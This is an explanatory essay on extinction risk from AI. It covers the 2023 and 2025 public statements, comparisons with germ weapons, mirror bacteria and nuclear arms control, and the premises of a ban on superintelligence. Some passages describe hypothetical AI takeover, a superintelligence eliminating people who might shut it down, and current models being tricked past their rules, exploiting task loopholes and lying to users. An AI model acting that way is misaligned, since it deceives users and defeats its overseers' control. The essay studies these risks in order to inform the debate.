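# Extinction risk from AI and the case against building superintelligence

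## The two claims and why they seem to conflict

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that every human dies because of AI. Most accounts of how that might happen focus on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, but several leading AI companies aim to build it. Since 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have publicly debated how dangerous it would be and whether anyone should build it.

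People answer those two questions in every combination. Some researchers who warn of extinction want a ban on superintelligence. The heads of the companies with the most powerful systems have signed the same warning and carried on building. Some critics think the talk of extinction is hype but still want the companies to stop.

### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known expression of the warning, a single sentence followed by a list of signatories. In the *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", "alongside" such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war.

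The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal. He later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. The statement's preamble gives a similar motive, that severe risks are hard to talk about and a public list would let experts see how many colleagues shared the worry.

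Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them. He thought that a menu of thirty interventions would dilute the message. Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI models. More than a thousand people signed it, few of them from the leading laboratories. The center's statement did not ask for a pause, and the laboratories' chief executives signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, signed as well. He told Fast Company, for *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the statement was broad enough to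 include him, because it sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, had also signed. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution given that some names on the pause letter were fake.

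A signature on this text is good evidence that a person thinks extinction from AI is worth worrying about. Hendrycks deliberately left out the question of whether superintelligence should be built, so signing is no evidence of a person's view on that.

### What the words mean

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least about as well as people do, though authors set the threshold differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the range and skill of one well-educated adult. They divided that into ten abilities worth ten points each, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 and GPT-5 (2025) at 57. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others, partly on the ground that human cognition was never general. For questions about extinction, the exact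 threshold matters less than how far a system exceeds it. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people, so a system could score 100 and still fall well short of superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence given above is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (the 2025 statement), which called in October 2025 for a prohibition until two conditions are met. Its preamble describes systems that outperform all humans by a significant margin on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the weaker phrase "most cognitive tasks", which brings the definition much closer to AGI.

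"God-like AI" is a more popular name, which spread through Ian Hogarth's April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times*, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). Hogarth, who had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic, complained that a three-letter acronym could not convey the enormity of AGI. By God-like AI he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. The name therefore implies autonomy and power as well as outscoring people on cognitive tasks. It also blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Hogarth introduces it as a better word for AGI, yet later says that much of the debate depends on whether AGI will be God-like or merely human-level.

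Hogarth's proposal also allowed for God-like AI to be built eventually. Experts would do all such work in a secure, isolated facility he called the Island, and attempts anywhere else would be illegal. A system could leave for commercial use only after its makers had shown it to be provably safe. He cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of the research.

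US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, including a program that suggests films. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who signed the 2023 statement, has said that Congress will reserve the term for models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it. Arguments about extinction and bans concern superintelligence in this older sense, and banning it would leave almost everything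 the order covers untouched.

The usual account of how a superintelligent system might kill everyone begins with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Hogarth retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic and, knowing the danger of badly specified objectives, requires that the by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The AI comes up with a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the chemical reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people die slowly. A gap between what people asked for and what they wanted is enough to cause such a disaster if the AI is sufficiently powerful, even if it bears nobody any malice.

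Extinction would also require loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues include cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. They treat misalignment as something that makes loss of control more likely. A system would need both the ability to escape oversight and a propensity to use that ability. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

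Loss of control need not end in extinction, though. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, in which people survive but the damage is permanent. Such outcomes fall under existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future. The 2023 statement is only about extinction, but Roose opened his news report on it with the phrase "existential threat", which makes the warning broader than the one people signed.

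### Compatible, and independent

The risk claim is that the possibility of extinction from AI is serious enough to be a global priority. The no-build claim is that superintelligence should not be built.

The risk claim is about a possibility and how much attention it deserves. It includes no probability estimate, and a person can reject it because they think the chance is negligible or because they think other problems should come first. Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, raised versions of both objections in TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*. He called the fear somewhat far-fetched and compared a preoccupation with extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry.

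The no-build claim is about an action and does not include a reason. Extinction could be the reason, but so could mass unemployment or the loss of civil liberties, both listed as concerns in the preamble to the 2025 statement. The claim also leaves open whether superintelligence should never be built or should not be built yet.

The two claims do not contradict each other, since both can plainly be true. That a technology might kill everyone is an ordinary reason not to build it. Krueger, who started the 2023 statement, has urged governments to prevent the development of superintelligence and suggested that they could, if less drastic measures fail, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both the 2023 and the 2025 statements. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, sees no tension either, and its *AI Safety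 Newsletter #65* describes the 2025 statement as building on the 2023 one.

The American senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, has recently made both claims. In a speech covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he said there was a real possibility that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His case for a ban needs this premise about caution, or something like it, because the possibility of extinction does not by itself imply that superintelligence should be banned.

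Neither claim entails the other. To get from the risk claim to the no-build claim, a person needs further premises about how the risk compares with the benefits, how far safety research can reduce it, and what happens if one developer stops and the rest do not. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at one in twenty. One thinks that superintelligence would end most disease and that a more reckless company will build it anyway if the careful ones hold back. The other believes neither of these things. They can agree on the risk claim and disagree on the no-build claim without either making an error of logic. The no-build claim doesn't entail the risk claim either, since a person who regards extinction by machine as science fiction may still object to superintelligence for what it would do to jobs or democracy.

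### Why they look like rivals

Much of the apparent conflict comes from who signed the statement rather than from the logic of the two claims. Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who were racing to build a technology while arguing that it poses grave risks. On the day the statement appeared, Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release and keep improving something they feared so much. She pointed out that people have a say in whether AI happens, unlike a tsunami. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who saw the warning as a distraction from the companies' own practices, including data theft and energy use.

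It would be a mistake to conclude from this that opponents of building superintelligence should reject the risk claim because the builders make it. Altman's or Hassabis's actions may be evidence of how sincere he is, or of what else he believes about benefits and rivals, but they don't affect whether the two claims fit together. Goudarzi's question in fact depends on the claims fitting together, since it has force only because the danger of extinction looks like a reason to stop.

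The impression also comes partly from opponents of building who reject the risk claim. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, is the best known. In a talk that Hogarth quotes, she called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and advised, "Don't attempt to build a God." (She was talking about AGI, but anyone who objects to that will also object to superintelligence.) Yet her institute, responding to the pause letter, dismissed existentially dangerous AI as hype that companies use to attract attention and capital. Anyone who learns about the debate from these critics will hear opposition to building together with scepticism about extinction. Many alignment researchers, who work on preventing misalignment, had been giving the same advice as Gebru, as Hogarth observed, but for different reasons.

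People speak of mitigating droughts and recessions, which happen whether or not anyone wants them, so "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" can also sound like a plan for living with a technology that is certain to arrive. Some early readers read it roughly that way. TechTarget presented the statement as a call for global regulation rather than a pause, and Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, welcomed it as a modest proposal to map the risks and guard against them.

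But "mitigating" refers to the risk, not the technology, and one way to reduce a risk is to avoid the activity that creates it. Krueger (2026) uses the word this way in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He writes that the main thing people must do to mitigate the risk is to ban the development of more powerful AI systems internationally, because other measures would not reduce it to an acceptable level. Two other signatories, Altman and Amodei, presumably had safety research and regulation in mind, and the sentence fits that reading equally well. The wording therefore doesn't settle whether to prevent superintelligence or manage it.

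The two questions allow four combinations of answers, and each has a well-known holder. The table leaves out how large each person thinks the risk is and whether their opposition to building is permanent. For everyone except Krueger, it relies on what they said and did up to mid-2023. The label "Favours building" is best supported for Hassabis, who, by Hogarth's account, co-founded DeepMind to create a system vastly more intelligent than any human. For LeCun, it is an inference from his job at the time and his mockery of the pause letter.

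| | Favours building | Opposes building |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes extinction risk seriously** | Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement and runs Google DeepMind | David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement and wants an international ban |
| **Does not take it seriously** | Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and called the worried "doomers" | Timnit Gebru, who wants well-scoped systems instead of AGI and whose institute calls the danger hype |

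## What the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war implies

The 2023 statement places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that people manage and live with. Some readers see this as another reason to think the signatories wanted governments to manage AI too, rather than stop anyone from building superintelligence. Whether the comparison supports that reading depends on which aspects of the three risks the statement compares.

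### Three readings of "alongside"

The comparison could mean that extinction from AI is about as likely as a pandemic or a nuclear war. It could also mean that preventing extinction from AI deserves about as much attention and money as preventing the other two, or that governments should use the same kinds of measures against all three.

The wording doesn't support reading the sentence as a claim that extinction from AI is as likely as a pandemic or nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety put no number in it, and Altman and Yudkowsky disagreed so much about the odds that they could hardly both have signed a sentence that specified them. Equal odds would also be strange to assert, because there have been at least five pandemics since 1918 and extinction from AI has no precedent. The sentence also lists human extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear wars in general, most of which would leave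 survivors.

The priority reading fits the grammar, since mitigation is what "should be a global priority" and "alongside" places that task among others. It also fits the center's stated purpose of getting people talking about severe risks. Equal priority doesn't require equal odds, since a hazard a hundred times less likely may deserve the same effort if it would do a hundred times the harm. But the ranking is too rough to derive a budget from, and the signatories didn't put AI first. Krueger's later phrase, "an overriding priority", is a stronger claim than the one he got hundreds of people to sign.

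Nothing in the sentence implies that AI needs the same remedies as pandemics and nuclear war. That reading would be hard to apply anyway, because the remedies for those two risks are so different. Health agencies prepare for pandemics with surveillance and vaccines. Governments try to avoid nuclear war through deterrence, arms control and hotlines between capitals. Anyone who argues that AI needs a treaty because nuclear weapons have one, or needs only oversight because virology has that, has to support the analogy with something other than this sentence.

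### Hazards that people have to make

The remedies differ partly because the hazards begin differently. A natural pandemic starts without anyone choosing it, when a pathogen evolves or jumps from animals to people. Nuclear weapons already exist, so a country that gives up its own still faces everyone else's. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and it won't unless people build it.

The most thorough way to mitigate a hazard that exists only because people make it is not to make it, because then there is nothing to contain or survive. But this works only if everyone capable of making it holds back, and it may mean giving up benefits that outweigh the harm. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, but few people who want safer roads want to abolish cars.

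Until 1945, nuclear weapons were a hazard that nobody had made yet, as superintelligence is today, and biologists can now make pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature. People have therefore tried to agree not to make such weapons or pathogens.

### Germ weapons and gain-of-function research

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members, now nearly every state, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except for protective or other peaceful purposes. These weapons already existed when the treaty was written, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because officials doubted their military value and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

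The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme even after joining it. Two biologists writing for Think Global Health cite that programme and South Africa's in the 1980s as cases of states secretly pursuing banned weapons. The convention shows that a permanent ban on making something is politically possible, even worldwide, but a signature is poor evidence that a state is complying. Whether the treaty bans something also depends on its purpose, so a scientist who makes a dangerous microbe for peaceful research may not be breaking it.

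Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals. Defenders hope to learn which natural strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to help prevent.

In the United States the critics have been winning. A policy to tighten oversight was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order that warned of widespread death. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than a year.

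The new policy, of July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the return of an eradicated disease among the outcomes that count as dangerous. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, justifies the ban by the lack of "commensurate benefits" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. An independent body will review other risky projects to make sure they fall outside the definition, according to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). The director of the National Institutes of Health called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life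 Sciences Research* (2026). The ban is a condition on public money, though, not a criminal law.

Infectious disease experts quickly objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, Infection Control Today reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Their objection has force because a virus may acquire the same mutations in the wild, and people who refused to make the dangerous strain may then face it unprepared. Arguments for building superintelligence first often follow similar reasoning, but the threat they cite is a rival company or country, since nature will never produce a superintelligent computer.

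### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists published an article arguing that mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make, should not be created. Some of them had hoped to make the bacteria themselves. Their article is the closest precedent for arguing both that AI poses an extinction risk and that superintelligence should not be built.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain that it would function as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all the molecules at once. So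 creating mirror bacteria can't be defended, as gain-of-function research is, on the grounds that nature might produce the same organisms anyway.

Immune systems might fail to stop a mirror bacterium because they rely heavily on molecules that fit together, and reversed molecules fit badly. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted the cutting process that lets immune cells recognise an invader, and they have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria leak through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and the body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked and kill the host, which might be a person, a farm animal or a crop plant. Outside the body, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They would still find food, because some nutrients have no handedness.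 Infected animals would carry them to new places, and an established population would go on infecting people for as long as it lasted.

Adamala and colleagues, most of whom began as sceptics, could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. This is a little short of predicting human extinction, and they did not estimate its probability. They still concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary.

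The scientists who argued against creating mirror life based their case on more than the risk. They argued that engineered safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories, could fail or be easy to remove. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at stake, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits were also small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. An opponent of superintelligence needs similar premises about safeguards, countermeasures and benefits.

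Adamala and colleagues asked only for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for steps to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for drugs, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue.

Scientists and funders have largely gone along with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* records that the US National Science Foundation was still funding attempts to build mirror cells in 2019. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had worked towards them herself, and in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* she said the idea was no longer science fiction. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly a hundred researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal.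 Two of the article's authors then wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. A footnote in the American funding policy published by ASPR that July includes the creation of mirror organisms in the policy's restrictions.

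There is still no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror cells. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, found no sign of one by February 2026. He also found disagreement about which research to prohibit. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles a cell's proteins, would make some drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. One proposal is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention.

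Some scientists think the alarm about mirror life is premature. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that it is less certain whether the bacteria would escape the immune system. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainty and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them.

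So far this restraint has required little sacrifice. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone could create mirror life, and no company's revenue depends on it. The case shows that experts can treat a catastrophe as merely possible, oppose creating its cause and keep working in the same field without contradicting themselves. It is much weaker evidence that a ban would last once the banned technology became feasible and commercially valuable.

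Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. This makes sense because a second mirror bacterium would protect nobody from the first. Whether the advice applies to superintelligence depends on whether the builder could control the result. A rival's project is no reason to start one's own if nobody could control what it produced, but if somebody could, being second might be very harmful.

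### Nuclear weapons, before and after

Governments had their clearest chance to forgo nuclear weapons before anyone had built one, and they hardly tried. The United States and Britain feared that Germany would build a bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the weapon was ready, and they refused.

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed what became known as the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity with military potential and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban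 and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Only one country had the bomb when the plan failed, so having so few nuclear powers did not make the bomb easy to give up. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would not disarm in return for only a promise. An agreement made before anyone had built a bomb would not have required either side to disarm first, but it might still have failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb and each government had reason to suspect the other of seeking an advantage.

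The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognised five existing nuclear-weapon states, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to civil nuclear power. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, including all five that the treaty recognised. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all.

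Most states have done without nuclear weapons, often under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, while states that have them have almost never given them up. Both facts are reasons to act before superintelligence exists. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a few countries keep what the rest renounce, and that compromise would not work for superintelligence if the danger is loss of control, because one uncontrolled system could threaten everyone, whoever built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore insist in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt must cover all countries. Kalra and colleagues take the same view of mirror life.

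### Where the precedents fit badly

Adamala and colleagues could call the benefits of mirror bacteria limited. Opponents of superintelligence can't easily say the same, because it promises enormous profits, which mirror bacteria never did. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt, concede that their treaty would give up useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people would keep today's AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries keep civil nuclear power. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This reply is a good one if the risk is anywhere near 10%, but someone who puts it at one in a million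 has no reason to accept it.

There is also no clear point at which an AI system becomes the kind a ban is meant to prevent. A mirror cell either grows and divides or it doesn't, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. AI systems improve by degrees, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They propose a deliberately low limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a single training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly four times that. Such a low limit has a real drawback, because it would forbid the training of systems no more dangerous than ones already in use. The mirror-life scientists accepted a smaller drawback of the same kind when they proposed stopping work at the complete genome, well before a living cell, but they knew what the later steps would produce.

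People who remember the Soviet germ programme worry that AI development could also be concealed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips, however, are easier to count than software. Scher and colleagues argue that training the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which gives inspectors something to look for. It is also harder to hide a data centre than to disguise a weapons laboratory as a vaccine plant. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that this could weaken their proposal.

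The comparison also leaves out the hope that AI would reduce the other two risks, perhaps by speeding up vaccine design or making arms control easier to verify. If that hope is sound, not building superintelligence could leave people more exposed to pandemics and nuclear war than they need to be. Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI, which falls short of superintelligence, could help monitor arms-control agreements and reduce miscalculation. But they expect a race to build AGI to make nuclear war more likely, by encouraging governments to automate launch decisions and to fear a sudden shift in the balance of power. They also cite analysts who warn that AI could help attackers invent new biological weapons. A slower or more cooperative route might avoid some of these dangers, so they don't rule out the hoped-for benefit. But anyone who counts fewer pandemics and wars as a benefit of building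 superintelligence must also subtract the ones that the race might cause.

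## The argument from extinction risk to not building

Like the case against mirror bacteria, the case against building superintelligence needs premises about more than the danger. Its defenders rarely list them, but most versions depend on these five:

1. People can build superintelligence with foreseeable methods.
2. Nobody now knows how to make it safe or controllable.
3. If it is unsafe, the result may be extinction, which allows no second attempt.
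4. The expected benefits do not justify that risk now.
5. Not building it is a real option.

Therefore, nobody should build it now.

### Why the risk alone is not enough

A patient with an otherwise fatal disease may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten, because refusing is worse. The same reasoning might justify building superintelligence despite the risk of extinction, so the argument against building it also needs a premise about the benefits.

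The argument also works only if holding back lowers the risk. Suppose a company's project carries a 10% chance of extinction, but if the company stops, its rivals will carry on and the chance will still be 9%. Stopping then lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

Even the figure of 10% can mean different things. Leaving aside people who might use AI to kill on purpose, the overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is a product of three chances:

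chance that someone builds it × chance that it is uncontrolled, if built × chance that everyone dies, if it is uncontrolled

A person who puts these three probabilities at 50%, 50% and 40% gets an overall risk of 10%. But anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence should leave out the first probability, which makes the risk of building it 20%. Doubts about whether superintelligence will ever arrive lower the overall figure, but they don't make superintelligence any safer to build.

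### Near-certain disaster and a one-in-ten risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

Their reasoning starts from how developers make AI. Developers don't write a modern system's behaviour by hand. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well in training. As Scher and colleagues point out, no one can then edit the weights to give the system a particular goal. Training rewards good performance, and a system can perform well without wanting what its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many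 descendants but produced people who love sweet food and use contraception.

A superintelligence would likewise have goals only loosely related to its training. It could pursue almost any such goal better with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off or build a competitor. People would die because the system killed them or used up what they need to live. They would lose any fight because the system would be better than they are at planning, science and persuasion.

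MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes much the same case and words its conclusion a little more cautiously, calling human extinction "the expected outcome".

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, make a weaker claim. They argue that alignment looks hard enough for success to be "far from guaranteed", and that this is enough to justify a halt. This moderate version requires a risk of only around 10%, so a person can accept it while thinking Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident.

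The difference matters when critics attack a single premise. For extinction to be more than 90% likely if someone builds superintelligence, the chance that it is uncontrolled and the chance that everyone then dies must each exceed 90%, so one plausible way to avoid either outcome is enough to defeat the claim. The moderate version can reach 10% with chances of 50% and 20%, and an objection that halves one of them still leaves a risk of 5%. However, the moderate version has a harder time arguing that the risk outweighs the benefits, because a 10% risk of extinction leaves a 90% chance that people survive to enjoy them.

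| Premise | If disaster is nearly certain | If the risk is around 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People can build it | Must show that foreseeable methods lead there | Must show the same |
| Nobody can yet control it | Must show that present methods would almost surely fail | Must show that they could well fail |
| Extinction may follow | Must show that an uncontrolled system would almost surely kill everyone | Must show a serious chance that it would |
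| The benefits do not justify the risk | Has little to defend, since the dead enjoy no benefits | Has most of its work to do here |
| Not building is an option | Must show that a halt is possible, but every builder has a selfish reason to join it | Must also answer builders who would accept a 10% risk rather than lose to a rival |

### Whether anyone can build it

Evidence from 2026 has made the feasibility premise much harder to dismiss. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents learned to do hours-long programming tasks in 2025. By March 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a nation state.

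AI's role in AI research matters more for this premise, because systems that help build their successors could shorten the route to superintelligence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

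The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

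Still, the result was a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR adds in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, now thinks superintelligence could well arrive within two years, and in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 if nobody slows development down.

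MIRI also expects AI to surpass human ability for a more general reason, which is that once computers could do a task at all, they have rarely stayed at the level of the best people for long. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and developers can give an AI ten times the computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. These comparisons make it unlikely that AI will permanently stop at human level, although Go is an easy case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

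In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an AI improving itself would run into diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. By the mid-2010s, keeping computer chips improving at their historic rate took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Some steps, such as building a chip factory, don't get faster just because other steps do, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Rendall and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, think Thorstad's argument may be among the strongest against one.

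A simple growth model makes the disagreement more precise. Let *A* be the capability of AI that does AI research. Suppose the amount of useful research grows as *A* to the power *a*, and the difficulty of each further percentage gain grows as *A* to the power *b*. Capability then grows at a percentage rate proportional to *A* to the power *a* − *b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, each percentage gain takes less time than the one before. If *b* is larger, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

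Thorstad in effect argues that the exponent *b* will be larger than *a*. METR's results suggest that *a* is larger for now, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and one year of acceleration isn't enough to predict what the exponents will be later.

The argument against building doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If Thorstad is right and superintelligence takes thirty years, people can still build it with foreseeable methods. A slow arrival would weaken the control premise more, since researchers would have decades to study systems just short of superintelligence.

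### Whether anyone could control it

Few researchers would say they already know how to control a superintelligence. The disagreement is about whether the methods that more or less work on today's models will keep working.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about later ones. Scher and colleagues think less of current models, pointing out that users can still trick them into breaking their developers' rules, and that the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users despite efforts to stop them.

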